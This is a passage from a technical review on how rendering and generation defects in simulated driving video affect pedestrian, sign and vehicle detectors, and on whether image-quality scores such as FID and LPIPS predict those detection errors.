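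Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for linear classifiers and extended it to nonlinear ones whose boundaries between classes are nearly flat. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculated that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 input values, random noise had to be at least 15 times larger than the worst-case defect. This factor is less than √2,500 = 50, probably because the calculation used an error tolerance of 0.01, so even rare unlucky draws of the noise counted.

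The 2016 paper also covers cases between random noise and a worst-case attack, in which a defect can combine only m randomly chosen patterns but combines them in the most harmful way. To change the classification, such a defect has to be √(d/m) times larger than an unrestricted worst-case defect. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each, and the average result was always within 10% of the prediction. In another demonstration, the patterns were shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A mixture of these words too faint to see made a network classify a photograph as a pineapple.

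Rendering defects probably affect a detector more than random noise does, but less than a deliberate attack. They tend to appear on objects, but nobody optimises them against the detector. A pedestrian of 20 × 50 pixels covers 1/1,440 of a 1600 × 900 frame. If the pedestrian's score depends only on those pixels, random noise confined to them changes the score about 38 (√1,440) times as much as noise of the same total size spread over the frame.

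The structure of these defects adds to their effect. Blur weakens every edge at once, and if a high pedestrian score depends on those edges, the small changes in score add up, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out. The rigid model of a walking person from the previous section replaces part of each shoe with pavement, which directly removes evidence of a foot.

The theorem is only an analogy here, because defects are not combinations of random patterns and renderers don't search for the most harmful combination. Measuring the angle between real rendering errors and a detector's gradient would show how closely they align. The first-order formula also holds only for small changes, so it doesn't apply to large defects such as a missing leg.

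### Errors that last for many frames

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability that it misses the pedestrian in three consecutive frames is 0.2³ = 0.008. If one persistent defect causes all the misses, that probability can be as high as 0.2, which is 25 times higher. A tracker that drops an object after three consecutive misses would therefore handle independent errors much better than persistent ones.

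Errors on camera images aren't independent between frames, because a lamp post that hides a pedestrian in one frame usually still hides them in the next. But a wrongly fitted shape stays in the stored scene, so tracking should help less against rendering errors than it would if those errors were independent.

*BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026) measures such persistence in generated video. Azer and Flohr used a diffusion model from NVIDIA to turn clips from the CARLA simulator into realistic video, then ran a pose estimator, a network that locates joints, on the result. If the left and right shoulders were swapped compared with the simulator's skeleton, the generated person was facing the wrong way. One version of the generator was guided only by each pixel's distance from the camera, while the BodyBridge version also received a colour-coded map of body parts.

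| Guidance | Frames with wrong facing direction | Changes between right and wrong, if errors were independent | Changes actually found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 53.0% | 50% | 12.8% |
| BodyBridge | 16.2% | 27% | 6.9% |

The third column is 2p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. People facing the wrong way in one frame tended to face the wrong way in the next. If each frame's state depends only on the previous frame, the BodyBridge figures imply that three frames in a row are wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 0.4% if errors were independent.

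These figures cover 390 tracks of people less than 15 m from the camera, and the pose estimator also makes mistakes that may persist. The figures measure errors in facing direction, not how often pedestrians are missed. Heading still matters for prediction, because although a tracker would smooth over a one-frame reversal, if the reversal lasted half a second it might well predict that someone stepping into the road is about to leave it.

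### Pedestrians

Azer and Flohr also give the clearest figures on how often a network can still recognise a generated person. They gave the pose estimator the simulator's box for each pedestrian or cyclist and counted how often it found a body there:

| Guidance | Under 15 m | 15–30 m | Over 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 90.6% | 64.0% | 22.9% |
| BodyBridge | 94.3% | 67.7% | 16.7% |

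Much of the decline with distance comes from the estimator. Even on the simulator's own images, before any translation, it placed only 12% of the joints of people beyond 30 m within half a torso length of their true position. The difference between the rows is more informative, since the scenes are identical. Guidance about the body improved results for nearby people but worsened them for distant people, who cover so few pixels that there is little body to guide. A detector's figures could be lower, since it would also have to find each person without being given a box.

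People close to the camera seldom vanished, but more often had the wrong pose. When distance was the only guidance, 66.6% of joints within 15 m of the camera were within half a torso length of the right place, compared with 81.2% for BodyBridge. In a related version given a map of the body's surface angles, about 71% of the joint errors that generation added involved a reversed body, a swapped pair of limbs or two limbs merged into one. A detector that only draws boxes might find nearly all of these people, but the errors would harm any network that uses posture to predict where they will go.

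The effect of an image defect also depends on the network, so measuring it on one network does not establish its size for others. When Azer and Flohr replaced their estimator with an older design, Keypoint R-CNN, BodyBridge's lead at close range shrank from 14.6 to 9.0 percentage points. Averaged over all distances, BodyBridge went from leading to trailing.

The evidence on pedestrians is weaker for reconstructed scenes. Lindström and colleagues report only averages over the ten nuScenes classes. NeuRAD, the renderer they used, treats every moving object as rigid, and they acknowledge that this limits its ability to represent pedestrians. Detection scores therefore probably fall more for pedestrians than for cars, but the averages don't show this and could hide a severe loss. If a detector had scored 0.40 on each of ten classes and its score for pedestrians halved, mAP would fall only from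 0.40 to 0.38.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for driving world models, cuts generated vehicles and pedestrians out of the frame and scores each class with a separate classifier trained on real images. It treats the classifier's confidence as a measure of realism. Low confidence can reveal a pedestrian that looks more like a post. However, a detector also has to locate the object, apply a confidence threshold and remove duplicate detections, so it may still miss a person who passes this test. *WorldLens* also has human raters judge pedestrians' body proportions and gait, which a classifier trained to say "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian" is unlikely to be sensitive to.

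### Traffic signs

Defects affect traffic signs differently from other objects because many signs look almost identical. A defect can blur a digit on a speed limit sign and leave the rest intact. Suppose a classifier gives "30" a score of 0.50 and "80" a score of 0.44. A defect that moves 0.04 from the first to the second flips the label, even though the combined score is still 0.94. The classifier will then probably report the wrong class with no indication of an error. People who deliberately alter stop signs also exploit small margins between classes, but a defect can cause this kind of error by accident.

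Thin markings do seem to suffer more than bulky objects when the camera leaves the recorded path. In *Driving View Synthesis on Free-form Trajectories with Generative Prior*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) rendered 18 Waymo sequences from positions up to 3 m to the side and ran a vehicle detector and a lane-marking network on the results. They compared the outputs with labels projected into the new views:

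| Renderer and measure | 1 m shift | 2 m shift | 3 m shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetGaussian, vehicles (average precision) | 0.592 | 0.585 | 0.570 |
| StreetGaussian, lane markings (overlap) | 0.267 | 0.212 | 0.172 |
| PVG, vehicles (average precision) | 0.544 | 0.510 | 0.470 |
| PVG, lane markings (overlap) | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.017 |

Between 1 m and 3 m, StreetGaussian lost 4% of its vehicle score and 36% of its lane score. With PVG, another Gaussian method, the lane markings almost disappeared. The two scores measure different things, and a thin line loses overlap quickly when it is slightly out of place. Some of the loss may also come from the unfamiliar viewpoint. Still, the strokes of a digit are much more like a lane marking than a car, so a vehicle score is a poor guide to whether signs are legible. Yang and colleagues did not test signs or pedestrians.

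Generated signs can also be wrong while looking perfectly sharp. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) describes a system that paints new signs into street images, and traces its typical failures to three causes:

- Some real signs in the training data carried small extra text beneath the digits. The model learned to add meaningless lettering to signs that should have none.
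- A guidance image fixed the outline of the sign. When three digits had to fit into a very flat ellipse, they came out squashed, and sometimes one was missing.
- The system took the sign's colours from the original photograph. If shadow, fading or dirt covered the sign, the new one got a colour cast.

A missing digit is the most dangerous of these defects because a 120 sign without its first digit becomes a valid 20 sign. A classifier that reports 20 has read the image correctly, but a test against the intended label would count an error. The developers found these failures among signs that a text-reading program read with low confidence, so such a program can filter out many of them. A clearly drawn wrong number might still pass unless the program also compares it with the intended number.

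Real photographs give some idea of what happens when a sign's details disappear. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) tests a multimodal language model, which answers questions about images, on traffic scenes. In one night scene, motion blur had smeared the symbol on a round overhead sign. The model answered "No restriction", although the sign did impose one and the data included a correct box around it. In another dark scene, the model called a distant traffic light green although its colour was unrecognisable. Both answers would permit the car to continue. These two examples don't establish an error rate, but the paper calls both patterns common in its test set.

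To measure how much blur a classifier tolerates, researchers need images in which they control the blur. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for such tests, with 105,500 rendered images of 211 German signs. A generative network adds dirt and scratches, and a physically based renderer adds light and shadow. Further steps simulate camera faults, including wrong exposure, lens flare, noise and up to 10 pixels of motion blur. The dataset records the settings for each image, so a tester can check whether errors rise with blur or with exposure. The size of the sign should make a large difference, because 10 pixels of blur is minor in the largest images, which are 389 pixels wide, but would span almost half the width of the smallest, which are 22 pixels wide.

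The dataset covers only faults of signs and cameras, so it doesn't include reconstruction errors such as floaters or digits merged by misalignment. A direct experiment would run a sign classifier on photographs of real signs and on reconstructions of the same views, then count the labels that change. There seems to be no published result from such an experiment, so claims about how reconstruction affects sign recognition are currently inferred from work on blur, lane markings and generated signs.

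Defects that persist as the car approaches could matter even more for signs than for pedestrians. A real sign looks larger as the car gets closer, and software that combines several readings can correct an early mistake. If the reconstruction has merged the strokes of a 3 into an 8, the digit still looks like an 8 up close, so later readings would repeat the mistake.

### Texture, corruptions and newer networks

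Networks' greater reliance on texture may explain why they react to defects that people overlook. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly named the object that supplied the shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly named the one that supplied the texture. Renderers often preserve a car's outline but smooth its surface, which should affect a texture-reliant network more than a person.

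A year later Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. Networks that did well on clean photographs lost much of their accuracy on the corrupted ones. Training on corrupted images became a common remedy, but it may not protect against rendering defects.

Lindström and colleagues fine-tuned three detectors on images with random noise, blur, colour changes and reduced resolution, then ran them on NeRF renderings. FCOS3D scored 13.5 mAP on the renderings both before and after fine-tuning, although it improved slightly on real images. BEVFormer, which combines images from several cameras into a view from above, rose from 29.1 to 31.0. PETR barely changed on renderings and lost 4.6 points on real images. FCOS3D reached 23.5 when the training data included NeRF renderings,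 so it could adapt to the defects when trained on them.

One explanation is that the artificial corruptions affect the whole frame equally. A detector can learn to handle noise across an entire image without having been trained on sharp street scenes that contain one smeared pedestrian. If so, a high score on a corruption benchmark is weak evidence that a detector will work on reconstructed scenes.

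FCOS3D, PETR and BEVFormer date from 2021 and 2022, and the evidence on newer networks is less direct. In *BodyBridge*, Azer and Flohr ranked their versions of the generated video by joint accuracy, once with their main pose estimator, from the YOLO11 family (2024), and once with Keypoint R-CNN (2017). The correlation between the two rankings was 0.95 at close range but only 0.60 between 15 and 30 m. Obvious defects seem to affect old and new designs in a similar order, while the results for smaller figures depend more on the network.

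Better textures alone don't appear to solve the problem. *WorldLens* (Liang and colleagues) found that world models with strong textures often broke the laws of physics, and that even attractive video could reduce the accuracy of pretrained perception models by 30–50%. This suggests that those perception models depend on more than texture. However, generated video differs from real video in many ways, including geometry and motion, so this comparison can't isolate the role of texture.

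A reconstructed street would allow a cleaner test because the camera positions are known. Researchers could paste a pedestrian's rendered surface into the outline from the matching photograph, and the photographed surface into the rendered outline, then run a current detector on both images. If the rendered surface caused most of the misses, the detector would be relying on texture, whereas if the rendered outline did, the missing legs would be the larger problem.

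## Detectors tested on reconstructed scenes

An engineer can use a recorded drive to measure how rendering defects affect a detector. The engineer holds out some of the photographs, reconstructs the scene from the rest, renders the held-out views, and runs the same detector on each held-out photograph and its rendering. The street, camera position and detector are the same, so any difference in the detector's output comes from differences between the two images.

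For several years, this comparison appeared mainly as a side experiment in papers about new renderers. Lindström (2026), in *Neural Rendering for Autonomous Driving*, lists UniSim, DyNFL and NeuRAD as examples and considers their test sets small by the standards of perception research. Lindström and colleagues at the driving-software company Zenseact and Chalmers University of Technology made the first large measurement in 2024.

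### The same 111 scenes, photographed and rendered

The team used 111 of the 150 validation scenes in nuScenes, each a drive of about 20 seconds filmed by six cameras. They excluded night scenes and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving could handle lens flare or water spray. They rendered the images with NeuRAD, a NeRF-based renderer that several of them had helped build. Each scene has about 40 labelled moments, and the team fitted NeuRAD without the photographs from those moments. This gave roughly 26,600 pairs, each consisting of a photograph and its rendering.

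All the rendered views were interpolated between photographs. The cameras take 12 pictures per second, so a car at 10 m/s moves about 0.8 m between pictures. At that speed, NeuRAD had photographs taken less than a metre in front of and behind each view it rendered.

Four networks that had trained only on real images then processed both versions. FCOS3D, PETR and BEVFormer detect objects in 3D. MapTRv2 draws a map of the road around the car, with lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings, and its mAP measures how well these lines match the true ones. All scores are on a scale up to 100:

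| Model | mAP, photographs | mAP, renderings | Relative drop | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2, usual data split | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |
| MapTRv2, separate areas | 26.6 | 23.2 | 13% | 67.1 |

The last row uses a different split of nuScenes, with 154 test scenes. In the usual split, many test scenes come from streets that also appear in the training data, so a mapping network can partly memorize the street layouts. When training and test areas don't overlap, MapTRv2 scores less than half what it does on the usual split, even on photographs.

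These losses are large for images that score decently on the usual quality metrics. NeuRAD's renderings averaged a PSNR of 26.5 dB and an LPIPS of 0.257 across the 111 scenes.

The percentages probably understate the gap for many simulations, since the test excluded night, rain and any departure from the recorded path. But nuScenes has lower-resolution cameras and lidar than datasets such as Waymo's, which makes it harder to reconstruct, so a company with better sensors might see smaller losses on similar daytime streets.

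### What the differences between models may show

PETR and BEVFormer have nearly the same mAP on photographs, but BEVFormer leads by 8.9 points on renderings. An engineer who compared the two only in simulation would wrongly conclude that BEVFormer is much better at finding objects. The gap between FCOS3D and PETR is about the same on both, at 6.4 points on photographs and 6.7 on renderings. A ranking from simulation can therefore be right, but the engineer can't tell from the rendered scores alone whether it is.

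BEVFormer's design may explain its smaller loss. FCOS3D processes one camera image at a time. PETR combines all six cameras, and BEVFormer does too, but it also carries over features from earlier moments. If a blurred cyclist is hard to recognise now, features from half a second ago may still contain enough evidence. Combining cameras can't be the whole explanation, because PETR does that and still lost almost half its mAP.

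However, the three detectors also differ in their image-processing layers and training, and the study tested only one trained version of each at a time, so almost any explanation would fit the results. A cleaner test would retrain BEVFormer without its memory and change nothing else. The benefit of memory might be small, since a badly reconstructed cyclist often looks just as bad half a second earlier.

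The mapping network's performance dropped less than the detectors'. Lindström and colleagues find this unsurprising because NeuRAD usually renders the static parts of a scene more accurately than the moving ones. Their explanation is plausible, although scores for road lines and objects aren't directly comparable. Even if it is right, good performance on road boundaries is weak evidence of good performance on pedestrians.

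### Detection agreement

For the object detectors, detection agreement is the average of two NDS values, with the photographs and the renderings taking turns as the reference. Two boxes count as a match if their centres are within 2 m. If R stands for the detector's boxes on the photographs, S for its boxes on the renderings, and NDS(A | B) for the score of boxes A against labels B, the formula is:

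DA = ½ · [NDS(S | R) + NDS(R | S)]

The agreement measure does not use the human-made labels. If the detector classifies a litter bin as a pedestrian in both the real image and its reconstruction, agreement rises, as it should, because a faithful simulator has to reproduce the detector's failures as well as its successes.

The swap matters because average precision, which makes up half of NDS, is not symmetric. Suppose the detector finds ten cars in a photograph and six of them in the rendering, with no false detections. With the photograph as the reference, the average precision is 0.6. With the rendering as the reference, the four extra cars count as false detections, and how much they lower the average precision depends on their confidence scores. If they were the four least confident boxes, the average precision is still 1, and the mean of both directions is 0.8. If they were the four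 most confident, it falls to about 0.44, and the mean is 0.52. Agreement therefore drops further when a rendering defect removes objects that the detector had detected with high confidence.

Detection agreement is an NDS score, half of which depends on finding the same objects and half on the quality of the matched boxes. Lindström's thesis describes it as the fraction of predictions that stay consistent, which conveys the idea, but the published numbers aren't fractions of objects. For FCOS3D the agreement is 46.3. If its matched boxes had an average quality of 0.7, the half that depends on finding the same objects would be only 2 × 0.463 − 0.7 ≈ 0.23. FCOS3D's detections may therefore have changed for considerably more than half the objects.

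For MapTRv2, mAP alone would have given the wrong idea of which test was more faithful. When training and test areas didn't overlap, the drop in mAP was smaller than with the usual split (13% against 16%), but agreement was lower (67.1 against 71.8). The network had fewer correct lines to lose on unfamiliar streets, while its output changed more between photograph and rendering.

Nobody should expect an agreement of 100, because even two photographs taken a fraction of a second apart would give slightly different detections. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) addresses this problem in experiments with a cone-detection network. It compares photographs with other photographs, as well as with simulated images, to measure how much performance shifts without simulation. The 2024 figures have no such baseline. If BEVFormer's agreement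 between two nearly identical photographs were 90, its 76.6 on renderings would be a much smaller loss than it seems.

An average over thousands of boxes is also a poor guide to any one of them. *Instance Performance Difference* (2024) applies the same idea to individual objects, pairing each object in a synthetic image with the same object in a photograph and checking whether a perception algorithm detects both well or both poorly. The two images don't have to be aligned pixel for pixel. Applying this method to nuScenes would show which pedestrians a detector finds in the photographs but misses in the renderings.

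### Moving the car sideways

To test extrapolated views, Lindström and colleagues chose 14 of their scenes in which they could move the virtual car 1 m and 2 m to either side without putting a camera inside another vehicle or a building. They ran only models that they had already fine-tuned on photographs altered to look like NeRF output, since these had coped best with the unshifted renderings. The gap at zero shift is therefore smaller than in the main test. Each cell for a detector gives mAP and then detection agreement:

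| Images | FID | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer | MapTRv2 (mAP only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 30.9 / 100 | 35.5 / 100 | 35.6 / 100 | 60.6 |
| Renderings, no shift | 52.0 | 23.3 / 61.6 | 27.5 / 71.3 | 32.3 / 77.4 | 59.2 |
| Renderings, 1 m | 77.0 | 19.9 / 42.6 | 25.4 / 63.5 | 29.6 / 68.3 | 51.5 |
| Renderings, 2 m | 95.7 | 16.5 / 39.7 | 22.2 / 53.8 | 26.9 / 59.5 | 39.6 |

The detectors ranked in the same order at every distance. BEVFormer was again the most robust, but even its agreement fell by 18 points over a 2 m shift. A normal traffic lane is wider than 2 m, so a simulated lane change would move the cameras further than this test did.

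No photographs exist from the shifted positions, so the team converted the labels and detections from the original photographs to the coordinates of the shifted car. This works for objects visible from both positions. But suppose a pedestrian stands 20 m ahead, partly behind a van whose rear edge is 10 m ahead. If the car moves 2 m sideways, the line of sight past that edge also moves 2 m at the pedestrian's distance, which is enough to hide the person completely or bring them into full view. The detections would then differ even if the rendering were perfect.

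Unfamiliar viewpoints cause a similar problem. Cars mostly drive near the middle of their lane, so training data contains few views from the edge of the road. This seems to have affected MapTRv2. On the same shifted images, it lost 33% of its unshifted mAP over a 2 m shift, while BEVFormer lost 17%. The difference surprised the team because the two architectures are fairly similar. In one case, the shifted car straddled the left road boundary, but MapTRv2 drew the boundary to the left of the car, as it would be on almost any normal drive.

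Lindström and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of image quality from that of the unfamiliar position. Their results suggest that both contribute. Training on rotated renderings recovered much of the loss in a related test with turned cameras, while FID got worse with every metre. Separating the two effects would require real photographs from the shifted positions. Without them, the table is best read as an upper estimate of the harm rendering defects do to these fine-tuned models at 1 m and 2 m, because some unknown part of each drop would probably occur with a real camera too.

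### Do image scores predict detector errors?

If an image score that is quick to compute could replace the detector test, engineers could check a reconstruction without labels and, with FID, without matching photographs. The 2024 study offers the best support for this idea. For each scene, the team computed the average PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID of the renderings and compared these with BEVFormer's detection agreement. All four scores tracked agreement, LPIPS and FID most closely and with the fewest outliers. The team concluded that perceptual similarity matters more for detection than exact pixel values.

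For the shifted scenes, Lindström and colleagues report the correlation between FID and agreement separately for each position. A value of −1 would mean that agreement falls in a perfectly straight line as FID rises, and 0 would mean no linear relation:

| Position | Correlation between FID and agreement |
|---|---|
| 2 m to one side | −0.78 |
| 1 m to the same side | −0.72 |
| No shift | −0.46 |
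| 1 m to the other side | −0.52 |
| 2 m to the other side | −0.71 |

All the correlations have the expected sign, but they are uncertain. If each data point is one of the 14 scenes, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.80 to +0.09 for the middle row and about −0.93 to −0.43 for the top row. The intervals overlap, so the correlation may not grow with distance.

Differences in scene difficulty could produce even a strong correlation between FID and detector agreement across scenes. A crowded street with many distant, half-hidden people is hard to render and also makes the detector unstable, so FID would be high and agreement low even if neither caused the other. Comparing several renderers on the same scene would help, because only the defects would vary. A scene-by-scene correlation for a single renderer doesn't establish that a renderer with a lower FID is better for testing.

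In his thesis, Lindström proposes using FID to judge how far the virtual car can leave the recorded path before agreement becomes too low. An engineer would first measure how FID and agreement relate on interpolated views, where photographs exist. But on the 14 scenes the relation was weakest for these unshifted views, where FID accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in agreement (0.46² ≈ 0.21). FID also changes with the viewpoint itself, so a limit based on unshifted views could be too strict or too lax.

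Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) studied the same question in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, with much less encouraging results. They tested 13 quality scores on simulator frames that a network had translated into a realistic style. Their vehicle data consisted of 1,064 real frames from KITTI, a dataset recorded in Germany, and matching frames from a game-engine copy of the same drives. They translated the simulated frames with two kinds of network, CycleGAN and pix2pix, and saved each at an early, middle and late point of its training. The detector was YOLOv3, and their measure of its error accounts for the area of the affected boxes, so a missed car in the foreground adds more to the error than one far away.

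The table below lists correlations between some of the scores and the detector's error, in the order early, middle, late:

| Score | CycleGAN | pix2pix |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.08, 0.07, −0.09 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.35 |
| Distance between network features | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.29, 0.20, 0.16 |
| Segmentation error, all classes | 0.05, −0.08, −0.09 | 0.26, 0.14, 0.01 |
| Segmentation error, vehicles only | 0.33, 0.21, 0.15 | 0.57, 0.55, 0.49 |

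For pix2pix, PSNR correlated positively with detection error, even though a higher PSNR is supposed to mean a better image. The feature distance in the second row, which is closely related to LPIPS, correlated weakly with the errors for pix2pix and not at all for CycleGAN. FID had a correlation of 0.24 with vehicle detection errors and 0.64 with steering errors in a second experiment, where a network kept a small model car in its lane. Lambertenghi and Stocco conclude that the scores for single images are highly inconsistent across tasks and translation networks.

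This finding is compatible with the 2024 nuScenes result because the tests differ. Translated game-engine frames have different flaws from NeRF renderings, YOLOv3 is an older 2D detector, and the correlations here are between single frames, which are noisier than averages over a scene. An engineer therefore can't assume that LPIPS or FID will predict errors for a new combination of image source and detector. The relation has to be measured each time by running the detector test that the score was meant to replace.

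### A ruined pedestrian in a good image

The bottom two rows of the table suggest why whole-image scores do poorly. Both rows use the same images and the same segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The upper row counts errors on road, sky and surroundings as well as vehicles, while the lower row counts only the vehicle class. With that change, the correlation for the late version of pix2pix rises from 0.01 to 0.49. Most of a street image is irrelevant to whether a detector finds the car, so errors there obscure the ones that affect detection.

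Even the vehicle score explained at best about a third of the variation in error (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The study excluded pedestrians because too few appeared in the images. Pedestrians usually cover far fewer pixels than cars, so a whole-image score should be even less sensitive to them.

In an example from Lindström's thesis, a real detector finds a pedestrian in the original photograph but misses them in NeuRAD's rendering of the same view, where they are blurred. The rendering has a PSNR of 28.51 dB. A copy of the photograph with a uniform colour shift has a PSNR of only 24.61 dB, so its squared error is about 2.5 times as large, but the detector's output is identical to its output on the original. The colour shift spreads its error evenly and leaves every outline intact, while the rendering concentrates some of its error on the pedestrian and blurs the outline used for detection.

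LPIPS and FID have the same problem because they also average over the frame. If LPIPS rose from 0.25 to 1 within a pedestrian of 20 × 50 pixels, which is 1/1,440 of a nuScenes frame, the average for the image would rise by only about 0.0005. The network's features also depend on neighbouring pixels, so the damage could spread beyond the pedestrian, but even if it affected five times the area, the average would rise by less than 0.003. The usual FID software shrinks each image to 299 × 299 pixels before computing features, which leaves the pedestrian about 4 pixels wide and 17 high. The network then averages its features over the whole image.

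These scores probably still correlated with agreement because a renderer's problems tend to occur together. When too few photographs cover a street or the tracked boxes are poor, the buildings, cars and people may all be rendered badly, and an average score can reflect that. LPIPS and FID are therefore useful for identifying failed reconstructions, but much less useful for certifying a scene in which everything is sharp except a pedestrian about to cross the road.

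Some researchers have started to score the important regions separately. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which presents a 3DGS simulator, reports PSNR for vehicles as well as for the full image. This is an improvement, but the vehicles are models of cars and lorries that the developers inserted after removing the recorded moving objects from the scenes. A comparable measurement for pedestrians would need a mask around each person and a perceptual score as well as PSNR, since a smear of roughly the right colour can have a fairly high PSNR.

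Class-specific segmentation also works on shifted views without a photograph from the same position, because a simulator can calculate from its 3D labels where a pedestrian should appear. An engineer could then check whether a segmentation network finds a person there. This is close to running a detector and has the same drawback, since a miss may come from an error in the network rather than a flaw in the image.

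Whole-image scores are still common. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses twelve similarity scores, including PSNR and SSIM, to compare camera images from real driving with images from two partly simulated test setups. It treats better scores for one setup as a sign of a smaller perception gap. The results for translated frames make that inference doubtful unless the detector's output supports it.

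### Gaussian splatting since 2024

NeuRAD takes several hours to fit a scene and renders too slowly for real-time simulation. Much of the field has since moved to 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS). SplatAD, a 3DGS renderer by some of the researchers behind NeuRAD, reaches competitive image quality after only minutes of training. According to Lindström, it surpasses its predecessors when trained for as long as they were.

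If the relation between LPIPS or FID and detection agreement holds for Gaussian renderers, BEVFormer should also lose less accuracy on their images. But that relation comes from a NeRF renderer, whose defects may affect a detector differently. Faster rendering does not by itself make pedestrians look more realistic. SplatAD, like NeuRAD, treats each moving object as a rigid body, so the cause of the blur in a walking person's legs remains. According to the thesis, it is an open question how accurately a renderer must reproduce such movement for tests that depend on it.

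There is much less direct evidence about detectors than about image quality. In May 2026 Lindström wrote that large studies of the real-to-simulation gap across models, scenes and rendering qualities "remain scarce". Newer work on 3DGS is often evaluated by appearance. *RealityBridge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a network that repairs 3DGS driving video, reports FID, PSNR, several measures of smooth motion, and a study in which 50 people chose the better of two videos. The system does use a detector during training. The network is rewarded when the detector's boxes on the repaired frame overlap with those on the unrepaired rendering, which discourages it from moving or deleting cars. But if the rendering had already lost a pedestrian, the reward would not encourage the network to restore that person, because the reward involves no photograph.

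The lateral-shift tests by Yang and colleagues come closer to a detector measurement. On Waymo scenes, StreetGaussian lost only 4% of its vehicle score between 1 m and 3 m. In the nuScenes test, BEVFormer lost 9% of its mAP between 1 m and 2 m, and FCOS3D lost 17%. The smaller loss on Waymo does not show progress from NeRF to Gaussians, because the Waymo figures cover only vehicles, come from a different detector and have no matching score on photographs. They show how performance changes with distance, but not how large the initial gap was.

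Image scores from different papers also don't show whether the gap has narrowed for a particular detector on a particular dataset. EVolSplat4D reached 27.78 dB on Waymo scenes and NeuRAD reached 26.5 dB on nuScenes, but the cameras, image sizes and streets all differ.

Repeating the 2024 test with a newer renderer would answer the question fairly directly. nuScenes is public, the study lists its 111 scenes by number, and the code for all three detectors is available. Researchers could replace NeuRAD with a current Gaussian renderer, keep the same detectors and held-out frames, and report scores for pedestrians and cars separately. If BEVFormer's 24% drop shrank to, say, 10%, the improvement would have to come from the renderer. Adding current detectors afterwards would show how much of the remaining gap comes from using networks from 2021 and 2022.

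## Detectors tested on generated and repaired video

In the nuScenes test, every rendering had a photograph of the same view. Video from a driving world model usually has no such photograph, so testers use the layout that guided the generator as the label. They expect the detector to find an object at each cuboid in the layout, even if the generator failed to draw one there.

### One missing pedestrian

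Suppose the layout has a pedestrian at the kerb, 25 m ahead, and the detector outputs no box there. The test records one miss for one labelled pedestrian, whatever the generated frame shows. If the frame shows a clear figure in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, the detector has the kind of weakness the test is meant to find, and it would probably miss a real person in the same place. But the frame may show an upright smear that a human viewer wouldn't recognise as a person either. Or the generator may have drawn bare pavement, in which case the detector was right to output nothing.

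Over many frames these cases mix:

measured recall = p_clear · r_clear + p_smeared · r_smeared + p_omitted · 0

A detector's measured recall on generated video depends on both the detector and how clearly the generator drew the labelled pedestrians. If the generator draws 70% of them clearly, smears 15% and omits 15%, a detector that finds 80% of the clear figures, 20% of the smeared ones and none of the omitted ones has a measured recall of 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.59. A detector that finds only 59% of clear figures would have the same measured recall on video from a perfect generator, but would perform much worse in a car.

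Invented objects distort precision in a similar way. Suppose the layouts contain 100 pedestrians, the detector finds 59 of them, and the generator has also drawn ten people where the layouts have no cuboids. If the detector finds eight of those ten, they count as false positives and its measured precision is 59/67 = 0.88, even though every box surrounds a person. Raising the score threshold to remove these detections would make the car miss more real people.

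A newly composed layout can also include people who are hidden from every camera. If a person's cuboid is behind a parked van, a good generator draws only the van, and the test counts the undetected person as a miss unless the software has checked the line of sight.

If the layout comes from a real recording, testers can recover some of the missing information by also running the detector on the recorded video. They then count misses in the generated version only for pedestrians the detector found in the recording. Such a miss probably comes from the generated image, although the count still doesn't show whether the generator smeared the person or left them out.

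### Six world models and three frozen networks

*WorldLens*, first released in December 2025, is the broadest test of this kind. Liang and colleagues ran networks trained on real nuScenes data, without further training, on video from six world models. A camera-only version of BEVFusion detected objects and drew maps, and ADA-Track followed objects over time. SparseOcc predicted occupancy by dividing the space around the car into small cells and marking what fills each one.

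All scores in the table are on a scale up to 100:

| Video | Detection (mAP) | Detection (NDS) | Tracking (AMOTA) | Map (overlap) | Occupancy (RayIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 36.6 | 44.7 | 36.3 | 40.6 | 37.1 |
| DiST-4D | 22.4 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 35.6 | 26.1 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 19.6 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 33.6 | 26.8 |
| X-Scene | 15.6 | 29.9 | 8.8 | 27.2 | 23.7 |
| DreamForge | 16.4 | 26.7 | 10.3 | 30.3 | 23.7 |
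| MagicDrive | 11.8 | 22.4 | 7.9 | 18.3 | 23.1 |
| OpenDWM | 9.4 | 22.0 | 6.9 | 27.6 | 24.8 |

AMOTA combines missed objects, false objects and mixed-up identities into one score, averaged over recall levels. RayIoU measures whether the first filled cell along each ray from the camera has the right class and roughly the right distance.

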